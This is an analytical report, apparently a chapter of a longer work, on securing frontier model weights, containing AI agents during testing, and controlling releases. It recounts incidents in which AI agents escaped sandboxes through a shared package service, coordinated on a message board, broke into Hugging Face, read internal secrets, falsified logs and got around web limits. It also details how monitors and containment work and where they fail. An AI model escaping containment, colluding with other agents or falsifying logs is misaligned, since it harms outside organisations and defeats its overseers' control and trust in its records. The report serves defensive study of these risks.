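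## Keeping the model's weights from being stolen

Anyone who steals the weights can bypass every deployment control, and the developer cannot reverse the theft. Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. The American research organisation RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

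RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. They also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. AI developers now use these levels as a common scale.

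| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates | None specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme | Two |
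| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, confidential computing | Four |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

The measures listed for each level are experts' judgements about how to reach it. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. So even if a developer has installed everything on the level 4 list, it has not shown that a state would fail to steal its model's weights.

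Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer or protect a forgotten second copy of the weights. RAND judged how likely a single operation is to succeed, so a developer that expects many attempts needs stronger protection, as in the example of the twenty groups.

Companies do not publish the level they have reached. The leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on the fifth level, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

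RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. The task force began work in March 2025 and published a first draft of the requirements a year later. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. They focus on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", which are groups of machines running minimal software inside a network with no outside connections.

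RAND has also extended the scale to cover ideas, such as how a company trains its models. A rival that learns these methods may be able to build a similar model without stealing anything large. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that methods are harder to protect than weights because weights are a huge file that a company can keep in one place, while a training method may be in code, documents and many people's heads, and an employee can give it away in conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only part of the method.

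### Reducing access and checking people

The first step in protecting a model's weights is to find every copy and delete the unnecessary ones, because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. The next is to reduce the number of people who can access the rest. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless this number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface makes this dispute less important, because it lets researchers run a model or measure its behaviour, which is what most of them need to do, without being able to copy the weights.

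For the most sensitive actions, such as moving the weights or changing the keys that protect them, the system should require approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. This prevents one dishonest employee, or a hacker with one stolen account, from completing the action. It fails if two employees collude, or if one approves the other's requests without checking them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

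Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by having the chip decrypt the weights only inside protected memory, which the rest of the server cannot read. The chip must also prove cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software before the developer's system sends it anything sensitive.

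RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and manufacturers do not design commercial chips to withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also extract data by combining individually permitted operations.

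An insider-threat programme guards against people who already have access, through background checks, monitoring for unusual activity and a way for staff to report concerns. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting. Only people with the highest grade could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry eventually restrict even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. Thiergart and colleagues also count as an insider an AI model that tries to copy itself out, but their first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

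Independent testing shows whether these measures work together. At level 3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the company's designs and code. The team should also act as a dishonest employee would. At level 4, testers repeatedly try to steal the weights. These tests reveal more than an ordinary security certificate, which mainly confirms that a company has suitable controls and follows them. But testers can still miss weaknesses, and few have the resources of an intelligence agency.

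For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should do first. Specifications for top-tier adversarial testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and helped design the research. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

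### Limiting the data that can leave

All these measures can fail if an intruder finds an unknown flaw. A limit on outgoing data is meant to hold even then. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used. A simple hardware device can enforce the limit without having to recognise an attack. Rinberg and co-authors report that Anthropic has adopted such limits.

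If the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the developer allows 1 gigabyte a day to leave, a complete copy would take 2,000 days, as Karvonen (2024) calculates in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. That is about five and a half years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

The calculation assumes that the thief has to send the whole file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the weights at least 16-fold, which could cut the transfer time from months to days. The table shows the effect on the 2-terabyte model.

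| Outgoing data allowed per day | Time to copy all 2,000 GB | Time if compressed 16-fold, to 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 2,000 days | 125 days |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| 1,000 GB | 2 days | 3 hours |

The last row is realistic for a popular product. According to *Text compression can help secure model weights*, OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, and a frontier model is about the same size. A limit high enough to serve customers would therefore let a thief copy the model in about a day. The thief could not use the whole allowance, though, because customers would get no answers and complain. If the thief could use only 1% of the 1,000 gigabytes without anyone noticing, the times would be those in the middle row.

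The method therefore depends on the weights being much larger than the output that must legitimately leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it does not hold. Their enclaves are easier to protect than a public service because they mainly serve the company's own research. A developer can also reduce the output, for instance by keeping the model's long private reasoning inside and sending out only the final answer.

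Another way is to compress the answers. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for each of 8 billion people. If each token took only a tenth of a bit, all the books would occupy 10 terabytes, a tenth as much as the weights. But the accompanying experiment only got below one bit per token, and Greenblatt thought a tenth of a bit unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights.

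Greenblatt gave the proposal to limit outputs about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence even if it didn't guarantee this. A later note is less hopeful because developers had begun to favour smaller models. Some of RAND's experts called output limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

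The limit also has to cover all copies of the weights together. If ten data centres each hold the weights and each allow 1 gigabyte a day, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in 200 days instead of 2,000. A network limit can't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive or using the model where it is. But it still helps to keep an intruder from getting a complete copy, because an intruder who has to stay inside the data centre to use the model risks discovery every day.

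### What developers commit to

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its protections. It aims to stop most attackers from stealing these models but does not promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

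Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, or that could automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to this alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets nearer-term goals, which the policy calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. By July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements that it has not published in full.

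OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people. It screens its staff, limits the rate at which they can access model parameters, restricts outgoing connections by default and commissions outside tests. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI does not state which attackers they should stop, so outsiders cannot compare them with a RAND level. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND level for each capability threshold, starting at about level 2 and rising for models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind also warns in the framework that some measures are much less effective unless other developers adopt them too.

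Some protections are beyond any single company. Private employers cannot investigate job applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for level 5. The American government also reserves its strongest certified encryption devices for itself and its contractors. Nor can a company deter a foreign state by threatening sanctions. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority.

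### Two events in October 2026

On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) reports that the company had found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. Officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed the weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

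If the accusation is true, the company screened and hired someone who was already a spy or later became one. But a microphone cannot be used to steal terabytes of weights, so the case does not show whether OpenAI's protection of them works. It fits better with the warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that ideas leak through people and conversations, which encrypting the weights does not prevent.

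Later that month Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents entered through third-party software, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they reached meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and internal messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the agents did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

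The intrusion shows that attackers can get into a frontier developer through an outside supplier's software, and that AI agents can find such a route quickly. It does not show whether the weights were within reach. A well-run company keeps them apart from its sales and personnel systems, but nobody has reported that Cathedral tested the barrier around them. Stolen messages and pay records could still help a more patient attacker choose which employee to deceive or bribe.

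The speed of the attack may also be a problem for RAND's scale, which ranks attackers largely by skill, staff and money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make less well-resourced adversaries stronger. If agents let a small criminal group do what once took a large one, a company's level 3 measures might no longer stop the attackers they were designed to stop.

### The cost to research and outside scrutiny

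Strong security slows research. Under the draft for level 5, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first have to pass tests and be cryptographically signed. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and staff would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. Developers that train one model across several data centres might have to change how they do it or stop. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Protecting ideas is even more intrusive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels to require limits on researchers' travel and communication.

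These protections also make outside scrutiny harder. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more access than a chat window gives, and in an enclave their code would have to go through the same tests and signatures as everyone else's. Companies also keep details of their defences secret. Anthropic, for example, removes passages from its public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers, but this prevents the public from checking whether the defences are adequate. A company can reduce both problems by letting vetted outsiders work inside its secure environment and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. These outsiders must not depend on the company for their income.

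### What security is worth when open models are close behind

Securing a model's weights cannot keep people from getting a capability if they can download another model that has it. RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model that is already public has no value. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. A sceptic can reasonably question whether a company should spend heavily, and slow its research, to protect a lead that will soon disappear.

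Delaying a thief's access by even a few months can be valuable. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one eight months after the closed model finishes training. Preventing a theft in the second month would then delay the thief by six months. If the danger is cyberattacks, defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws with the closed model's help. Six months would help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and stocks of protective equipment usually take longer. A thief might also publish the weights, which would give everyone access sooner.

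The length of the delay also depends on which models and abilities are compared. An open-weight model may match a closed one on general tests but lack a particular dangerous ability, perhaps because its developer filtered the training data. The closed model's weights are then still worth protecting. Companies also use unreleased models internally, so the gap between public models understates what a thief could gain. Thiergart and colleagues address this case by designing for a company close to automating its own AI research. A rival that stole such a company's model could use it to build the next one.

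Another objection is that good security might make the world less safe. A reader reviewing Greenblatt's proposal thinks protecting weights is probably beneficial, but sees a reasonable case that security strong enough to stop states would make an AI race safer to join. A company that fears theft may hesitate to train a dangerous model, because its rivals might get it too. This is a good argument against treating security as permission to go faster, but it only weakly supports leaving existing weights exposed, since criminals could steal them as well as rivals, and a race could continue anyway.

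A developer should therefore base each model's security level on how far its dangerous abilities exceed those of models anyone can download, and review that level as open models catch up. When the gap closes, keeping the weights secret loses most of its safety value, but the developer still has to keep attackers from altering them. A hidden flaw added by an attacker could harm every customer who relies on the model, even if a sound, similar model is free to download.

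## Containing AI agents while they are trained, tested and used internally

Securing a model's weights protects them from theft, but it does not limit what the model can do when its developer runs it. Developers run their models as agents long before release. Much of today's reinforcement learning consists of practical computer tasks, many safety tests need an agent that can run code, and employees use unreleased models for everyday programming. Containment has to limit what the agent can access in all of these settings.

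Researchers discussed this problem, under the name "boxing", before such agents existed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "Oracle AI", which would be sealed off from the world and could only answer questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people reading them. In 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy argued that even testing a powerful AI before using it might be unsafe, because the AI could have reasons to tamper with its test environment or copy itself onto the internet. They surveyed how computer security could help developers build a container for it.

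A modern sandbox has more openings than those boxes. An agent that repairs software has to download the ready-made code packages that the software depends on, and an employee's coding agent has to change the company's real code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns sandboxes to the research stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use. This makes sense, because a sandbox protects less when an agent's job requires more real access, so safety depends more on noticing trouble quickly.

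### The barriers and what each one assumes

A developer begins by choosing where the agent's code will run. A container gives a program its own files and processes, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. Both are secure only if the agent cannot find a flaw in the software that isolates it. This is less certain for containers, because a flaw in the shared kernel can break the isolation of every container on the machine. A container specialist makes the same criticism ("Containers don't contain") in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

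A firewall outside the sandbox limits the agent's network access by blocking every connection except those to approved destinations. This works only if no approved destination can forward the agent's requests elsewhere. For example, if the sandbox can reach a server that downloads packages from the internet, the agent can access whatever it can get that server to fetch.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire soon. The developer has to know what the task needs, which is hard when the task is open-ended. Least privilege also depends on the agent not coming across other people's credentials, but agents often do, because people leave passwords in old files and on public web pages.

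Developers often run thousands of agents at once, so they also have to separate the agents from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a thousand can find a way out of its sandbox. Among 10,000 isolated agents, about ten will escape. If the agents can exchange messages, one of them can share its method and all 10,000 may escape. Separation requires that the agents share nothing that can carry a message, which rules out almost any shared service that stores data.

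Logs of what the agents did are useful only if they are complete and the agents cannot alter them, so the developer should record commands from outside the sandbox and store the logs where no agent can write.

People can't read thousands of long logs, so other programs monitor them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Small detectors called activation probes first inspect the model's internal activity. Another model then reviews the suspicious cases, an agent investigates further, and a fuller automated investigation follows. The probes use little compute and can run all the time, so the investigators, which use more, are needed for only a few cases.

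The later layers also read the agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. In a separate study, OpenAI found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs than when they also saw this reasoning. That is plausible, since a command to list the files on a server may look harmless without the reasoning behind it. But the method assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points to research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this is not always true. Training can also make the reasoning less reliable, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to minimise this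 risk.

Somebody must have the authority to stop a run. That person can act only if an alert reaches them, they understand it and they can find the run. A program can also stop a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. An automatic stop avoids waiting for a human decision, but it works only if the classifier recognises the attempt and false alarms are rare enough that staff leave the classifier switched on.

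### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past nearly all of these barriers while the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed.

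The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. But they all used the same internal service to get software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The table gives the sequence of events from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing; nobody had noticed |
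| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | One internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden access around this time |
| 27 June | Some explored the internal network during an ExploitGym run, which set off a security alert | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use of the service made it fail | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
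| 8 July | They got out again through flaws nobody knew about, and started a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | They took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A security alert led staff to investigate, and they made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.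 The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the week of 7 to 13 July. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they point out.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

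Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task and join the others. Many had already worked out the hidden code by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

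Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on. Some earned high rewards for answers they had obtained this way. A developer that rewards an agent for getting around obstacles in training should expect it to try to get around a sandbox too.

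Contact with other agents made matters worse. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and held back, but went ahead after another agent posted a message approving it. Other agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Separating agents therefore also keeps badly behaved ones from influencing those that would behave well on their own.

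### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.6 with several protections that the test lacked: instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used, but not of the agents in this test.

Later experiments suggest that these protections would have helped. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident.

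OpenAI had a reason to switch off some of these safeguards, because a classifier that blocks hacking makes a test of hacking ability meaningless. But it could have kept a monitor that looks for an agent leaving its sandbox without affecting the test, since the agent was supposed to solve the task inside the sandbox.

OpenAI found that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but for its investigation OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. An escape that looks different might be harder to catch.

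An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had two earlier chances to act. The late-May observations did not reach the leaders who handled the July failure of the package service. In June the alert worked and staff correctly traced it to the test, but they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* rightly emphasises these missed warnings, because better detection alone would not have corrected that 27 June decision.

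It is less clear how far investigators can trust the logs. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both could be right if they examined different records. A company that reconstructs an accident from logs still needs to know which records an agent could have changed.

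### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while other research and product work continued. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI paused partly because of the incident and partly because it had found that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability.

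The new isolation is designed for the possibility that an agent may take control of any one component. Compromising a single sandbox or service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of machines. A reviewer can check such a design by asking, for each component, what an agent in full control of it could reach, a test the old design would have failed at the package service.

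OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Companies short of chips will be tempted to exempt work that looks low-risk. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor this test.

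OpenAI also changed its rule for when to stop an activity. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system finds concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required proof that it was safe to continue.

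On 19 July, the security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. If staff had received the alert at once and followed the new rule, they would have paused the activity by about 12:33, more than two hours before the theft. But they only connected the alert to ExploitGym later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all work of a given type, and wants runs to end automatically if nobody answers an alert.

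Even stopping the research model took time. OpenAI began ending the active tests on 19 July, blocked ExploitGym from running the next day, and reported by 23 July that everything using that family of models had shut down. On 29 July it found and shut down another copy that was still in occasional use. Developers therefore need an inventory of running models as well as a way to stop them.

Pausing the agents within an hour of detection would have been enough in early July, when they took three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face. But an hour is too long for some escapes, such as the earlier example of the coding agent, where an upload took four minutes. Anthropic's classifier suits such cases better because it blocks the action itself. OpenAI says it also aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

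### What a hazard analysis would have required

Most of OpenAI's changes address questions that analysts using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) would have asked before the accident, though this judgement is made with hindsight. The table shows the method's questions applied to the test as it stood in June.

| The situation in June | The question | The requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the package service did | What could an agent reach if it controlled this service? | No service within an agent's reach may offer a route to the internet |
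| All the agents used one service with the same login | How could one agent influence another? | Each run gets its own login and storage |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during the test | Who would notice an agent outside its task? | A test with fewer safeguards must have more monitoring than the product |
| On-call staff could let a suspicious run continue | What if nobody gives the command "stop"? | Staff pause the run unless they can show that it is harmless |
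| Staff could restart testing after fixing known flaws | What if "restart" comes too early? | Testing resumes only after staff have explained how the agents got out and what they did |
| Some tasks might have no solution | What will an agent do if it cannot succeed? | Agents can report a task as impossible, and training rewards them for doing so |

The first requirement would have been the easiest to find. OpenAI already knew that uncontrolled outside connections were a risk, and had allowed the package service because agents needed it. STPA assumes that safeguards can fail, so an analyst would have had to ask what would happen if the package service failed, without needing to foresee the particular flaws that the agents found. A fixed local copy of the approved packages, on a server with no outside connection, would have closed that route to the outside.

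The question about early restarts might have been the most valuable. Staff resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after taking the damaged service offline, and the agents were on the internet again early on 8 July. They had removed the shared login and fixed the flaws they knew about, but those responsible did not yet understand that agents had been working together. An analyst who listed "restart" as a command would have asked what the person giving that command needs to know, which might have led somebody to collect the observations from May.

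The requirement to separate the agents would have been harder to find, because many analysts would have drawn a single agent in the diagram and could have missed it. ExploitGym had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, but few people would have predicted from this that hundreds of agents would attack another company. A good analysis would probably have produced the first, third, fourth and fifth requirements in the table. Together these would have made the breach much less likely, even if the analyst could not predict how the agents would behave.

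OpenAI has since moved towards doing this work in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The July tests show why such documentation should cover evaluations as well as training.

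### Anthropic's agents on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during its own tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

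Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. The first search missed the fourth case because the company did not have a correct list of which tests were connected to the internet. Developers should record this information when they start a test.

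In these cases a single agent worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and did not hide its actions. In some cases it tried to stop. The models' belief in their instructions may not excuse them, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A developer therefore cannot count on a model to notice that its sandbox is open and then stop.

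Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. In October it reported milder cases from a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
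- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the practical effects minimal. It also considered the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. They are still informative because in the last two groups of cases, Claude met a limit and went around it, as OpenAI's agents had done on a much larger scale.

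*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company had already paused some training after the summer's incidents. The teams it had reassigned had to meet set security criteria before returning to their previous work, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

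### Containment and realistic tests

Testing an agent without internet access is safer but less like real use. Real websites change, require payment and have forms with real consequences, and a copy made for a test may lack whatever would have made the agent misbehave. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An agent may therefore behave well in an obvious imitation but differently elsewhere. There is also a case for removing safeguards during tests, because anyone who stole the model would run it without the developer's filters.

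The British government's AI Security Institute used to deliberately give models internet access when testing their hacking ability. It tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default.

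In all the serious cases, a model without its usual safeguards could reach the open internet. The British institute had allowed access, a configuration error had provided it in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's agents had gained it by breaking out. Few tests need both internet access and a model without its usual safeguards. Testers need realistic targets to measure how well a model can hack, but these can be copies of real software on a closed network. They may need real websites to learn whether an agent will respect a website's rules, but they can leave the safeguards on because they are testing how the product will behave.

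The strongest objection to closed tests is that they would have missed much of what the July incident revealed. The agents combined passwords that strangers had left in public with several previously unknown flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to the test or its risks. A copy of a single program contains no such passwords and no neighbouring systems to move into, so testing a model on one could lead a developer to underestimate what someone who stole it could do. To find out, the developer can build a larger imitation with many connected systems and planted passwords, or pay a willing company to serve as the target while people from both sides watch and can cut the connection.

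Tests that are meant to be closed also need a check that they are. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This check would take almost no effort, and it should have caught an open connection like the one in Anthropic's four cases. It would not have caught the indirect route through OpenAI's package service, which only an attempt to break out could have revealed. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its sandboxes regularly to find such routes.

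Anthropic's decision also has a drawback, because evaluations on live websites revealed some of the October cases. Without that access, more of what the company learns about its agents' behavior on real sites will come from employees' everyday use. That use cannot be isolated from the internet, so its safety depends on the agents' permissions and on monitors that act before an agent submits a form.

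## Controlling who can use a released model and what it will do for them

Once a developer is satisfied with its internal tests, it has to choose how to release the model, and that choice determines which deployment controls it can use afterwards. There are four main forms of release, though companies often mix them.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Controls the developer keeps | Can the developer reverse it? |
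|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Staff and invited testers | All of them | Yes |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has approved | Contracts, identity checks, logs, filters, withdrawal of access | Yes, except for help the model has already given |
| Hosted access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Filters, rate limits, monitoring, account bans, updates | Yes, with the same exception |
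| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only what training built into the model, plus licence terms | No |

In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra was an internal-only model. Its hacking ability was one reason for OpenAI's training pause, and OpenAI could not rule out that it met the "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI planned to let government agencies and a few safety organisations test Astra, so even an internal model may have some outside users.

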